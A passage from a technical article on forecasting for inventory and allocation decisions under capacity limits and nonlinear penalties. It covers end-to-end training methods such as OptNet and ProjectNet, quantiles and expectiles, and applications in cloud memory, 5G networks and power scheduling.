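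Suppose the current forecasts are 90 for A and 80 for B, so the orders are 90 and 30, and actual demand turns out to be 70 and 60. The cost is 20 × 1 for leftover A plus 30 × 4 for missed sales of B, a total of 140. Raising A's forecast by one unit moves one unit of capacity from B to A and raises the cost to 145, so training lowers A's forecast. Raising B's forecast to 81 changes neither order, so the gradient for B's forecast is zero. Over many days, A's forecast settles at 73.3 and B's stays at 80, which gives the best orders.

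With three products the same procedure can fail. Suppose we add a product with b = 3, h = 1 and demand uniform between 0 and 100. The best orders are then 67.3, 34.5 and 18.2, with an expected cost of 264.5. If training starts from the three critical quantiles, 90, 80 and 75, the first orders are 90, 30 and 0. A's forecast again falls to 73.3, where moving a unit between A and B no longer saves anything. At that point no small change in any forecast lowers the cost, so training stops. The firm stocks none of the third product, and its expected cost is 276.7, about 5% above the minimum. If training starts from forecasts of 30 each, which fit within the capacity, it reaches the best orders. A forecast that gives the best orders therefore exists, but whether training finds it depends on the starting point.

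Zero gradients are a bigger problem when costs are linear and the firm has to forecast the cost coefficients, such as travel times on a road network. As the forecasts change, the best route stays the same for a while and then switches abruptly. Liu shows that the decision loss is then piecewise constant, and that multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number never changes it. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the forecasts. Cristian and colleagues explain vanishing gradients mainly through this linear case. In the newsvendor problem, the firm forecasts demand, and some of those forecasts do affect the orders, so only part of the gradient vanishes.

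### OptNet and ProjectNet

OptNet, which Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced in 2017, solves the optimisation problem and then differentiates the equations that hold at the solution to find how the solution changes with the forecast. It works on quadratic problems, so Cristian and colleagues add to the newsvendor cost a small penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared orders, leftovers and shortages.

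In the three-product example, this penalty removes the obstacle. With forecasts of 90, 80 and 75, the penalised optimiser orders 90, 28.75 and 1.25, so the third product is no longer at zero. Raising its forecast by one unit now moves a quarter of a unit of capacity to it from B, which is worthwhile because another unit of the third product saves 2.95 on average, while another unit of B saves 2.56. The penalty is also small enough that using the best orders as forecasts still returns those same orders. Cristian and colleagues state that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original at this weight. If that held for every forecast, the gradients would also be the same and the penalty would not help. In this example the two solutions differ slightly, and that difference provides the missing gradient.

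OptNet is slow, because it still solves the problem for every past day at every training step. ProjectNet, the method that Cristian and colleagues propose, replaces the solver with a short neural network. Starting from orders of zero, it repeats the update

qₜ₊₁ = π(qₜ − η·∇g(qₜ, u) − γ·L(u)·qₜ),

where u is the forecast, ∇g is the slope of the cost with respect to the orders, η and γ are step sizes, and π moves the result back to within the limits. Without the last term this is ordinary projected gradient descent. The matrix L(u) is learned beforehand, so that a handful of updates already gives cheap orders. The researchers then train the forecasting model by differentiating through those updates, and never solve the exact problem.

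The extra term makes the updates converge to the solution of a slightly different problem, whose cost includes a penalty of γ/(2η) times qᵀLq. Cristian and colleagues prove that the cost of the resulting orders exceeds the optimal cost by at most the value of this penalty at the true optimum. A larger L speeds up convergence but allows a larger error. The projection π has a similar trade-off. For linear limits, it repeatedly corrects one constraint at a time. With too few repetitions the orders may break a limit, but with many the result approaches the exact solution, whose gradient may be zero. In a matching problem with 2,500 variables, ProjectNet's solutions were up to 12.5% better than those of gradient descent after the same small number of steps, but gradient descent did better when both ran longer.

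A further theorem bounds the increase in decision cost from training the forecasting model with an approximate optimiser instead of the exact one. The increase is at most the approximation's average error on the forecasts of the model trained with it, plus its average error on the forecasts of the model trained with the exact optimiser. The approximation therefore only has to be accurate for forecasts that these two models produce. Cristian and colleagues suggest using observed demands as examples of such forecasts, but under a shared limit observed demands can be unlike the forecasts. In the two-product example, demand for A ranges from 0 to 100 while its best forecast is always 73.3. Cristian and colleagues also allow training the approximation on other data, which could include the model's own forecasts.

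A simpler method drops the optimiser and keeps only the projection. If the forecasts add up to more than the capacity, the firm subtracts the same amount from each until they fit. Every forecast then affects the orders, as long as no order reaches zero. In the three-product example, training from 90, 80 and 75 now reaches the best orders. The trained numbers are about 109, 76 and 60. The first exceeds any possible demand for A, so the three numbers are requests for stock and poor guides to likely sales. Cristian and colleagues tested gradient descent with such a projection on a version of the problem without features, where sample average approximation can find the best orders for the data exactly. Gradient descent cost 32.53 against the optimal 32.528 at a capacity of 10, 9.669 against 9.661 at 20, and 4.181 against 4.173 at 30, a gap of at most 0.2%.

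### An earlier version as a two-level program

Muñoz and colleagues had already written end-to-end training as a bilevel program, an optimisation problem whose constraints contain other optimisation problems. The upper level chooses the forecasting model's coefficients to minimise the total cost of past decisions. The lower level has one problem for each past day, which requires that day's decision to be optimal for its forecast.

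To solve it, they replace each lower-level problem with its optimality conditions. Some of these conditions require a product of two quantities to be zero, and standard solvers fail on them. One remedy is to let the products be slightly above zero and reduce the allowed excess step by step, which is fast but finds only a local optimum. The other is to represent each of these conditions with a yes-or-no variable. In some problems, including the placement of stock across a network, this gives a mixed-integer linear or quadratic program that a solver can solve to global optimality, though the search may be slow. This global search would avoid the dead end in the three-product example.

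Ties between decisions cause a subtler problem. Suppose both products have a shortage cost of 4, the capacity is 120, and the model forecasts demand of 120 for each. Every way of splitting the 120 units then has the same predicted cost. The bilevel program can break this tie separately for each past day, using the split that best fits the demand that actually occurred. The forecasts therefore seem to perform very well on past data, but they give no guidance on how to split the stock on a new day. To avoid this, Muñoz and colleagues require each lower-level problem to have a unique solution. The epidemic allocation in the previous section would often violate this requirement, because unmet need counts equally in every region.

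*Application-Driven Learning Applied to Reserves and Demand Prediction* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) develops a similar two-level method for electricity systems, where point forecasts are practical because most system operators schedule power plants with models that take a single demand forecast. Sample average approximation would account for uncertainty, but its solution depends on which sample the operator draws, and market participants may not accept prices that depend on a random draw.

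### An experiment with 50 and 100 products

Cristian and colleagues tested end-to-end training on a newsvendor problem with a shared limit, using 500 observations of features and demand. They compared it with sample average approximation without features, a nearest-neighbour version that uses only the past days most similar to the new one, and predict-then-optimize with a forecasting model fitted separately from the decision. The table shows the average cost of the decisions, with the running time for one pass through the training data in brackets.

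| Method | 50 products | 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation | 20.1 (under 1 s) | 6.6 (under 1 s) |
| Predict-then-optimize | 19.5 (1.1 s) | 6.3 (1.3 s) |
| Nearest-neighbour sample average approximation | 19.6 (under 1 s) | 6.2 (under 1 s) |
| OptNet | 18.7 (73 s) | 5.9 (504 s) |
| ProjectNet | 18.5 (16 s) | 5.6 (52 s) |

ProjectNet cost 5% less than predict-then-optimize with 50 products and 11% less with 100. It also cost slightly less than OptNet and was five to ten times faster. The accompanying text contradicts the table by reporting that ProjectNet costs up to 5% more. The paper does not give the unit costs or the capacity. Each cost includes a shortage that no method could have avoided, so the share of avoidable cost that end-to-end training removed is unknown. The results for 50 and 100 products are also not comparable, because doubling the number of products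 cut the cost by two thirds and the paper does not explain why.

The experiment is also weak evidence for choosing between a point forecast and a set of quantiles. Cristian and colleagues generated demand by passing the features through a random neural network, and they describe no added noise. If the features determine demand completely, the mean, the 0.9 quantile and the quantile at the shifted level are the same number on any given day, and a perfect model trained on squared error would give the best orders. The gains in the table therefore come from coping better with an imperfect model, and the experiment doesn't test the problem of not knowing which quantile to forecast under a capacity limit.

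The comparison did not include quantile regression. The natural way to use it here would be to fit a grid of conditional quantiles for each product and search for the shadow price each day, but no published study seems to compare this method with end-to-end training under a capacity limit. The theory of Elmachtoub and his co-authors, described earlier, suggests that the result would depend on whether the demand model is right.

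### Forecasts that training barely pins down

In the two-product example, changing B's forecast from 80 to 50 or 1,000 would make no difference in training. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, study a milder form of the same problem in battery trading, where the operator forecasts prices instead of demand, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. If the battery wastes no energy and ends the day as full as it began, adding the same amount to every forecast price changes nothing, because the operator sells exactly as much electricity as it buys. With a 15% energy loss, the level of the forecast matters a little, but only because of the lost energy.

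Shifting the whole forecast up or down therefore barely changes the decision-focused loss. On data from the Indian electricity market, raising the whole forecast by 573 rupees per megawatt-hour, the shift that reduces the loss most, lowered it by only about 0.3%. As a result, training moves the level very slowly. After 150 training steps at each refit, the forecasts were on average 2,449 rupees too high, and after 5,000 steps they were still 427 too high. The level that would minimise the full training objective, which included some squared error, was within about 35 rupees of the accurate one, so most of the error came from stopping early.

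An error in the level would do little harm if the battery operator used the forecasts unchanged. But the market has a price cap, and operators may cut forecasts down to it. Suppose actual prices are 5 and then 10, the cap is 10, and a trade costs 4 in total. With a forecast of 7 and 14, the operator buys and then sells, for a profit of 1. If the operator first cuts the forecast to 7 and 10, the expected gain of 3 is less than the cost, so the operator doesn't trade, even though the mean squared error has fallen from 10 to 2.

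In the first year of data, the forecasts trained for 150 steps earned 660,000 rupees per megawatt less than perfect foresight would have. Training for 5,000 steps reduced the shortfall to 458,000, but an ordinary regression fell short by 445,000 and a plain average of three standard forecasts by 408,000. On 1,158 later days, the average again beat all five decision-focused variants, earning 47,000 rupees a year more than the best of them, or about 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight. Longer training did not change the ranking. Mukherjee and Panda limit this conclusion to the variants they tested, and the costs in their problem are linear, unlike a newsvendor's.

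Their remedy is to take the forecast's level from a separate model and train only the forecast's shape on the decision loss. In the first year, this reduced the loss after 150 steps from 660,000 to about 490,000 rupees. A firm with a shared capacity could do something similar by forecasting the last product in its queue with ordinary quantile regression at the critical ratio. In the example, the orders stay the same while the capacity is 120, but if it rises to 170, the firm pays 98.9 instead of 126.7.

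## Which forecast is right when both too much and too little are penalised?

Even without a capacity limit, the penalties alone may not determine which quantile to forecast. With a single quantity to choose, this happens if the penalty grows faster than the error, or if any shortage triggers a fixed charge. A point forecast that leads to the best decision still exists in these cases, but its quantile level depends on the distribution of demand.

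### Penalties proportional to the error

Many allocation problems have the same structure as the newsvendor problem. A hospital schedules nurses, a network operator reserves bandwidth, a cluster scheduler allocates memory to a job and a power company plans an hour's generation, all before the need is known. If the penalty is b for each missing unit and h for each unused unit, the amount with the lowest expected penalty is the quantile of the need at the critical ratio, b/(b + h).

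*Goal-Oriented Probabilistic Forecasting for Dynamic PRB Allocation in 5G Networks* (Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio, 2026) uses quantile forecasts to allocate capacity in mobile networks. A 5G network divides its radio capacity into physical resource blocks (PRBs), and the operator reserves some for each antenna beam ahead of time. Reserving too few degrades the service, while reserving too many wastes energy. The paper assumes that the penalty for a missing block is nine times the penalty for an unused one, and derives a quantile level of 0.9 from this ratio.

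The forecasting models were trained on five weeks of hourly traffic from 150 beams, then used to forecast traffic a week ahead for 450 other beams. One test week directly followed the training period, and the other came after a four-week gap. The table gives the operating cost, which equals the average pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile. LSTM and DeepAR are recurrent neural networks, and the temporal fusion transformer is a neural network that forecasts all hours of the week at once.

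| Model | Amount allocated | Cost, week 6 | Cost, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal time-series model (SARIMA) | Mean forecast | 0.117 | 0.155 |
| LSTM, squared error | Mean forecast | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| LSTM, normal distribution | 0.9 quantile | 0.081 | 0.139 |
| DeepAR, normal distribution | 0.9 quantile | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| DeepAR, pinball loss | 0.9 quantile | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| Temporal fusion transformer, pinball loss | 0.9 quantile | 0.075 | 0.116 |

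The reported saving of up to 43.6% compares the transformer with the LSTM that allocates its mean forecast. The saving is 36% against the time-series model, which has a lower cost than that LSTM. Neither baseline includes a safety margin. An LSTM that forecasts a normal distribution and allocates its 0.9 quantile costs 39% less than the one that allocates the mean. Training on the pinball loss instead of a normal distribution reduced DeepAR's cost by only about 2%. As in the bakery study, most of the saving comes from having a sensible safety margin.

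In week 11 the ranking changed, and DeepAR with a normal distribution had the lowest cost. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues attribute this to a shift in traffic. They think the shift hurts models trained on the pinball loss more because these models fit the old quantiles closely. They recommend the transformer only if the operator retrains it periodically.

The cost formula also omits the energy saved by switching off a cell, which an operator can do when the cell's allocated capacity falls to 10% or less. In week 6, the time-series model's allocations were that low 28.5% of the time, and the transformer's never were. The saving isn't proportional to the unused capacity, so if it is large enough, the 0.9 quantile is no longer the lowest-cost allocation.

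### A fixed charge for any shortage

Memory in a computing cluster looks like the same problem, since too little is much worse than too much. But a job that runs out of memory often crashes, whether it was short by a little or a lot. Bader, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Memory Allocation in Distributed Clusters with Predictive Modeling*, study jobs that build software at SAP, where developers had set memory limits by hand. They minimise

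5 × (share of jobs with too little memory) + (total memory allocated ÷ total memory used).

This cost does not depend on the size of a shortage, so it does not yield a critical ratio. The researchers instead searched for a good quantile level between 0.90 and 0.99. They fitted two tree-based models at that level, took the larger of the two predictions for each job, and multiplied it by a safety factor tuned between 1 and 1.15. The most useful feature was the memory used by the job's direct predecessor.

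The table shows three settings of the method and the developers' limits. The last column applies the cost formula to the reported rates.

| Allocation | Jobs with too little memory | Over-allocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' manual limits | 4.17% | 148% | 2.69 |
| Low waste | 12.6% | 25.5% | 1.89 |
| Balanced | 2.89% | 44.51% | 1.59 |
| Low under-allocation | 0.20% | 78.2% | 1.79 |

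Compared with the manual limits, the balanced setting cut the number of under-allocated jobs by about 31% and the wasted memory by 70%. The weight of 5 makes the penalty for a failed job equal to five times the memory an average job uses. Bader and colleagues chose this weight by trial, but the balanced setting has the lowest penalty of the three for any weight between about 2 and 12.5.

A single level for all jobs is still a compromise, because with a fixed charge the best level depends on the distribution of demand, as in Arrow and colleagues' example. If any shortage costs a fixed charge A on top of b per unit short, each unit left over costs h, and f is the density of demand, the best amount satisfies

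F(q) = (b + A·f(q))/(b + h).

With b = 9, h = 1 and A = 20, the best quantile level for exponentially distributed demand is 0.90 if mean demand is 100, 0.92 if it is 10 and 0.97 if it is 1. When demand varies over a small range, each extra unit is more likely to prevent a shortage, so the firm should cover a larger share of cases. Likewise, a scheduler facing a fixed charge should use a higher quantile for predictable jobs than for erratic ones.

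Fixed charges also make the forecast harder to learn. On past data, the number of shortages stays constant as the order rises, then drops when the order reaches one of the past demands. The gradient of this number is zero between drops, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the order. The expected cost can also have several local minima, because the density f can rise and fall. Trying a limited set of levels and safety factors, as Bader and colleagues did, avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

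### Exactly which penalties lead to a fixed quantile

Proportional penalties are not the only ones for which a quantile at a known level is best. In his 2011 paper, Gneiting describes the whole class, which he calls generalized piecewise linear. Let g be a function that never decreases. The penalty for forecasting q when the outcome is d is then

- α·(g(d) − g(q)) if the forecast is too low,
- (1 − α)·(g(q) − g(d)) if the forecast is too high.

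With g(q) = q, this is the pinball loss. With other choices of g, it is the pinball loss applied to the transformed forecast and outcome.

The theorem, which Gneiting credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), has two directions. If the penalty has this form, any α-quantile is a best forecast, whatever the distribution, provided that g(d) has a finite mean. If g is strictly increasing, nothing else is best. The converse needs three conditions:

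- The penalty is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is exactly right.
- It changes continuously with the forecast.
- Its slope with respect to the forecast exists and is continuous wherever the forecast differs from the outcome.

Under these conditions, if the α-quantile is a best forecast for every distribution with a bounded range, the penalty must have the form above.

The first direction holds because an increasing transformation preserves order. Gneiting's *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* gives the example of a wind farm whose power grows with the cube of the wind speed up to a limit. Its owner sells surplus power at a loss and buys missing power on the spot market, so the penalties are proportional to errors in power. Suppose the wind speed is uniform between 0 and 10 metres per second, below the limit. The 0.9 quantile of speed is 9,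 and its cube, 729, is the 0.9 quantile of power. The owner can therefore forecast either speed or power at the same quantile level. The mean does not have this property, because the cube of the mean speed is 125, while the mean of the cubes is 250.

To see why the converse holds, suppose demand is either a or c, with a below c, and a has probability α. Every x between them is then an α-quantile, so all of them must have the same expected penalty. As x rises, the extra penalty when demand is a must therefore cancel, in expectation, the saving when demand is c. This has to hold for every a below x and every c above it. Changing a leaves the saving the same, so the extra penalty can't depend on a. Likewise, the saving can't depend on c.

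For a firm, this means that the cost of one more unit during a surplus may depend on how many units it has already ordered, but not on the size of the surplus. Likewise, the saving from one more unit during a shortage may depend on the order size but not on the size of the shortage. The ratio between the cost and the saving must be the same at every order size. The theorem does not cover the fixed charge, which makes the penalty jump when the order reaches demand, but the example with three levels shows directly that no fixed quantile is best in that case.

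If the firm doesn't know its g, it can still compare forecasts. According to *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), every penalty in the class is a weighted mixture of simple penalties, each of which applies only when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a particular threshold. If one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every g.

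Percentage penalties are a common case outside the class. For example, a contract may charge a supplier for unmet demand as a share of total demand, and the supplier may count surplus the same way. Each missing unit then costs b/d and each surplus unit costs h/d, where d is demand. Gneiting proves that the best forecast for such a penalty is the usual quantile of a different distribution, whose density is the original density divided by d and rescaled. With b = 9 and h = 1, the best order for demand uniform between 50 and 150 is 134, which is the 0.84 quantile of demand. For demand uniform between 10 and 190, it is 142, the 0.73 quantile.

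The supplier can't know these levels in advance, but it can still learn the orders by running quantile regression at level 0.9, with each past day's pinball loss divided by that day's demand. This is easy to solve because it remains a linear program. Firms often judge forecasts by the absolute percentage error, a symmetric version of this penalty. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52% of respondents used it. He warns that it favours forecasts well below the mean or median.

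### When penalties grow with the square of the error

Ghosh, Sahare and Mukhoti (2020), in *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand*, argue that for critical goods the loss can grow faster than the size of the shortage or surplus. A shortage of a chemotherapy drug can interrupt a patient's treatment, and a surplus is hazardous to dispose of.

Suppose a shortage costs b times the square of the units short, and a surplus costs h times the square of the units left over. One more unit now saves an amount proportional to the size of the shortage and wastes an amount proportional to the size of the surplus. The best order balances the two:

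b × (average units short) = h × (average units left over).

Both averages include days when the quantity is zero. The newsvendor condition depends on how often demand exceeds the order, while this one also depends on the size of each day's error. Statisticians call the solution an expectile, a term Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. Its level is τ = b/(b + h), the same as the critical ratio. When b = h, the expectile is the mean.

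With b = 9 and h = 1, if demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the average shortage is (100 − q)²/200 and the average surplus is q²/200. The condition becomes 9(100 − q)² = q², so 3(100 − q) = q and the best order is 75, the 0.75 quantile. If demand is exponential with mean 1, the average shortage is e^(−q) and the average surplus is q − 1 + e^(−q). The condition simplifies to 8e^(−q) = q − 1, so the best order is about 2.04, the 0.87 quantile. With proportional costs, the best order would be the 0.9 quantile in both cases, which is 90 for uniform demand and 2.30 for exponential demand.

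Assuming the wrong shape of penalty can be expensive. If the true costs are quadratic, ordering 90 in the uniform example costs 2,460 on average, 31% more than the minimum of 1,875, and ordering the mean costs 4,167. If the true costs are proportional, ordering 75 costs 56.25 instead of 45. For exponential demand, the 0.9 quantile and the expectile are close, so ordering the quantile instead of the expectile under quadratic costs adds only about 3%.

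Ghosh and colleagues generalise the penalty to any power m of the error. For demand uniform between 0 and D, the best order is

q\* = D/(1 + (h/b)^(1/m)).

For exponential demand, the result is an equation that the firm has to solve numerically. The table shows what the two results give when b = 9 and h = 1.

| Power m | Uniform on 0 to 100: order | Level | Exponential, mean 1: order | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
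| 1 (proportional) | 90 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 (squared) | 75 | 0.75 | 2.04 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 63.4 | 0.63 | 2.36 | 0.91 |

As the power m grows, the order for uniform demand falls towards 50, the middle of the range, because the largest possible errors dominate the cost. Exponential demand has no upper limit, so the order eventually rises to guard against rare, very large shortages. Even with b = h, Ghosh and colleagues find that the order rises from the mean at m = 2 to 6.2 times the mean at m = 20.

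The expectile's level is known in advance, even though the corresponding quantile level is not. A model can therefore learn the expectile directly by minimising b times the squared error on days when the forecast was too low and h times the squared error on days when it was too high. For a linear model, the firm can start with ordinary least squares, give weight b to the days with a shortage and weight h to the others, refit, and repeat until no day moves from one group to the other. Gneiting also shows that, under the same three conditions as before, the expectile at level τ is always best exactly when the penalty is one for which the mean is always best, multiplied by τ when the forecast is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high.

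Quantile regression can still find the right order in the common case where the features shift and stretch the distribution of demand without changing its shape, because the expectile is then at the same quantile level every day. For uniform demand that level is 0.75 on both ordinary days and market days, and for normal demand it would be about 0.81. The firm could fit several quantile levels and keep the one with the lowest quadratic cost on held-out data.

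An expectile is more sensitive to extreme demands than a quantile. Suppose past demands were 40, 55, 60, 80 and 120, and b is three times h. The 0.75 quantile is 80, and the expectile is 85. If the largest demand had been 240, the quantile would still be 80, but the expectile would be 136. This is appropriate if large shortages cost so much more, but one mistyped sales figure could have the same effect. To check an expectile, a firm has to compare total shortages with total surpluses, which should be in the ratio h to b, instead of counting how often demand stayed below the forecast, as it could with a quantile.

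### Other convex penalties

Real costs rarely grow as a single power of the shortage or surplus. Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov point out in *Newsvendor Problems* that a minor shortage may cost little while a major one damages a company's reputation. A shop can often sell a small surplus at a discount but not a large one. For such costs, there is generally no formula that gives the best order as a quantile of demand.

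If the penalty is convex in the order, the best order is still the one where the average saving from one more unit equals the average waste. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) studies a penalty that is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it, with different weights for forecasts that are too high and too low. The best forecast under this penalty approaches a quantile as the threshold shrinks and an expectile as it grows. For example, suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100, and the weights are 9 for forecasts that are too low and 1 for those that are too high. The best order is then about 82 with a threshold of 20, 90 with a threshold near zero, and 75 with a threshold of 100 or more.

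When a cost mixes different powers of the forecast error, the best quantile level depends on the spread of demand as well as its shape. The table gives the best level for uniform demand under three costs. The first is the usual proportional cost with b = 9 and h = 1. The second adds half the squared error to the first. The third is the square of the units short plus 10 for each unit left over.

| Range of demand | Proportional | Proportional plus half the squared error | Squared shortage, proportional surplus |
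|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The levels in the last two columns move in opposite directions. In the second cost, the squared part penalises shortage and surplus equally and dominates when errors are large, so the best order approaches the mean. In the third cost, only the shortage penalty is squared, so greater uncertainty calls for a larger margin. A level tuned for a firm's largest store could be badly wrong for its smallest one, even if both stores have identical costs.

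The second cost shows how far a mild departure from proportional penalties shifts the level. Its best order satisfies

F(q) = (b − (q − μ))/(b + h),

where μ is mean demand. The margin above the mean, q − μ, has the same effect as the shadow price of capacity in the earlier sections. If the margin is small compared with b + h, the critical ratio is nearly right.

### Learning orders under nonlinear costs

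A firm that knows its cost function can skip the quantile level and choose the rule that would have cost least on past data. Liu and colleagues at Lancaster University propose an integrated method that does this. It extends Ban and Rudin's approach by choosing a model's coefficients to maximise total past profit, whatever the shape of the profit function. If that function is piecewise linear, the method is quantile regression. Other profit functions may not be differentiable everywhere, so standard solvers don't guarantee the best coefficients, but the researchers found that this caused no serious trouble in their experiments.

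The first simulation used 20,000 demand series with a seasonal pattern. In the nonlinear case, the seller buys each unit at 8 and sells it at 20. The seller can sell about 30 leftover units on a secondary market at 5 each and pays 4 to dispose of each of the rest. Shortages carry a penalty that grows with the square of the shortage. The best order is at about the 0.56 quantile of demand. The simulation compared the integrated method with a two-step method that assumes normal errors.

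When both methods used the correct demand model, they earned almost the same profit. The integrated method earned slightly more with little data and, with 40 observations, took about a tenth of the other method's computing time. When the model left out the seasonal pattern, both methods lost about 14.75% of the profit that perfect foresight would earn, and more data did not help. When the model included an unnecessary term, the integrated method did better with little data but about 0.1% worse with a lot of data. The integrated method's advantage is therefore mostly in small samples, and including the right features in the model matters more than the choice of method.

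The researchers also tested a staffing problem, using daily bed numbers from a large British hospital between April and October 2020 and one nurse for every three beds. Each surplus nurse costs 10, or 6 if another department can use the nurse, and a shortage costs the square of the number of nurses missing. They trained on 100 days at a time and tested one day ahead on 80 days. For this hospital and these costs, the best plan has enough nurses on about 80% of days. Across four different time-series models, the two-step method had enough on 95 to 97.5% of days and the integrated method on 75 to 85%. The integrated method had the lower average cost with all four models.

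When the researchers let standard software choose the time-series model, the cost difference nearly disappeared. The large gains appeared when the demand model was poor, which agrees with the theory of Elmachtoub and colleagues. The test covers one hospital during the pandemic, and the researchers took the cost parameters from other studies.

A firm that is confident that demand follows a particular family of distributions can estimate the best order from much less data. If demand is uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best unbiased estimate of the optimal order uses only the largest observed demand. In the example with a best order of 75, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.6 with 20 observations, compared with 9.7 for an estimate based on average demand. It depends heavily on demand being uniform, however, because a single unusually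 large demand would determine the order. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) notes that few researchers have estimated nonlinear newsvendor orders without assuming a distribution.

### Scheduling electricity generation

The best-known test with mixed penalties is a scheduling problem from *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017). A power system operator plans generation for each of the next 24 hours using more than eight years of data from a real grid. Each hour's cost is 50 per unit of shortage, plus 0.5 per unit of excess, plus half the squared difference between generation and demand. Generation may not change by more than 0.4 from one hour to the next, because power plants can't adjust their output quickly.

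Without the limit on changes, each hour would be a separate problem of the kind in the table above, with a critical ratio of 0.99. If demand were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, in the same units as the limit, the squared part of the cost would lower the best quantile level only to 0.986. With a standard deviation of 10, the best level would be 0.81. So the more accurately the operator can forecast, the closer this task is to a plain newsvendor problem.

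A limit on how much generation can change between hours links the hours and can raise or lower the optimal quantile levels, whereas a shared capacity can only lower them. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 1 in one hour and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the next, and each unit of shortage costs b = 9 and each unit of surplus h = 1. The critical quantiles are 0.9 and 1.4, but generation can rise by only 0.4. The best plan is to generate 0.95 and then 1.35, which are the quantiles at levels 0.95 and 0.85. The operator generates more in the first hour than would be best for that hour alone, in order to be ready for the second. An optimiser that treats 0.9 and 1.4 as certain demands would choose 1.0 and 1.4, which costs about 3% more on average.

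An operator certain of a feasible demand path would generate exactly that path, so the argument from the previous section still applies, and one forecast per hour can lead to the best plan. Donti and colleagues instead trained a model to forecast a probability distribution for each hour, using the cost of the resulting plans as the training loss. Its plans cost 38.6% less than those from a model trained on squared error and then combined with stochastic optimisation. The plans from the squared-error model also accounted for uncertainty, so the saving can't come only from adding a margin to a mean forecast.

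Cristian and colleagues reran the task with ProjectNet on data from PJM, which coordinates electricity across 13 American states. Their forecasting network had two layers of 200 units and used features such as temperature, holidays and the time of year. They tested it on the last year of data. ProjectNet's plans cost less than 5% more than those of Donti and colleagues' method, and a pass through the training data took 1.45 seconds instead of 5.33.

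The difference in speed grows with the length of the plan. OptNet took 1.54 seconds for a one-day plan and 35.47 seconds for a six-day plan, while ProjectNet took 0.12 and 0.07 seconds. ProjectNet's plans had costs more than 50% lower when the learned matrix in its updates could change with the forecast than when the matrix was fixed.

Replacing the optimiser with a network that maps features straight to decisions may not work as well. According to *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022), which includes the same kind of scheduling task, such a network needs a lot of data to learn the problem's structure. Methods that keep a forecast and an optimisation step already contain that structure.

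### A newsvendor with quadratic costs

Cristian and colleagues also repeated a newsvendor test from Donti and colleagues. In this test, shortages and surpluses each carry a proportional and a quadratic charge, and the purchase cost rises faster than the quantity bought. Demand takes one of a few values, and the model forecasts the probability of each. The table shows the average cost on test data, with average training time in brackets.

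| Possible demand values | Predict-then-optimize | Donti and colleagues | ProjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.98 (under 0.1 s) | 13.30 (4.2 s) | 13.07 (2.4 s) |
| 10 | 28.40 (under 0.1 s) | 26.0 (9.9 s) | 25.65 (4.2 s) |

Training on decision cost with ProjectNet reduced the average cost by 18% with five demand values and by 10% with ten. The two end-to-end methods differed by less than 2%, so the gain came from the training objective rather than the way of computing gradients. All three methods forecast a whole distribution, so the experiment does not test whether a point forecast would have done as well.

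In principle, a single number would have been enough as the forecast here, though it need not equal the order. Suppose buying q units costs q²/2 and a shortage costs the square of the units short. A firm certain that demand will be 30 would order only 20, because the last ten units would cost more than they save. If 20 is also the best order under uncertainty, the firm should forecast 30, because it would order too little if it forecast 20. With a single product, the order rises smoothly from zero without limit as the forecast rises, so every possible order has a forecast that leads to it.

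## When is no point forecast enough?

Under a capacity limit or nonlinear penalties, one number per product could still lead to the best decision, even though nobody could identify that number in advance. When a firm can pay extra for flexibility, there may be no such number. For example, before a hospital knows how many patients each of its two wards will get, it may hire some nurses who can work on only one ward and others who can work on either but cost more. The flexible nurses are worth the extra cost only because the hospital is unsure where the patients will be, so a planner who treats a forecast as certain has no reason to hire them.

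Researchers call this kind of problem a newsvendor network, a name that goes back to Van Mieghem and Rudi (2002). The firm buys several resources in advance and assigns them to several classes of customer once it knows demand. Warehouses that can each supply several regions also fit the model. Er and Liu, whose paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in 2026, show that such a problem may not have a decision-corrected point forecast and prove exactly when it does.

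### Buying first and assigning later

Write qⱼ for the amount of resource j that the firm buys, cⱼ for its cost per unit, and pᵢ for the cost of each unit of class i demand that the firm fails to serve. The firm minimises

Σⱼ cⱼqⱼ + E[Σᵢ pᵢ × (unserved demand in class i)],

where the unserved demand is what remains after the best possible assignment. With one resource and one class, a leftover unit wastes c and a missing unit loses p − c. This is the newsvendor problem with h = c and b = p − c, so the critical ratio is 1 − c/p.

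A point forecast is attractive here because the full distribution covers so many variables. Six classes of patient over 24 hours give 144 uncertain numbers a day, many of which may be correlated. Planners of call centres and emergency departments therefore often replace random arrivals with their average rate, a method called fluid approximation. The error this causes vanishes as the system grows. If customers arrive independently and average 10,000 an hour, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the mean, whereas at an average of 4 an hour it is 2, or half the mean. Er and Liu look for point forecasts other than the averages that would give the best purchase in a system of any size.

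### A flexible resource that no forecast would buy

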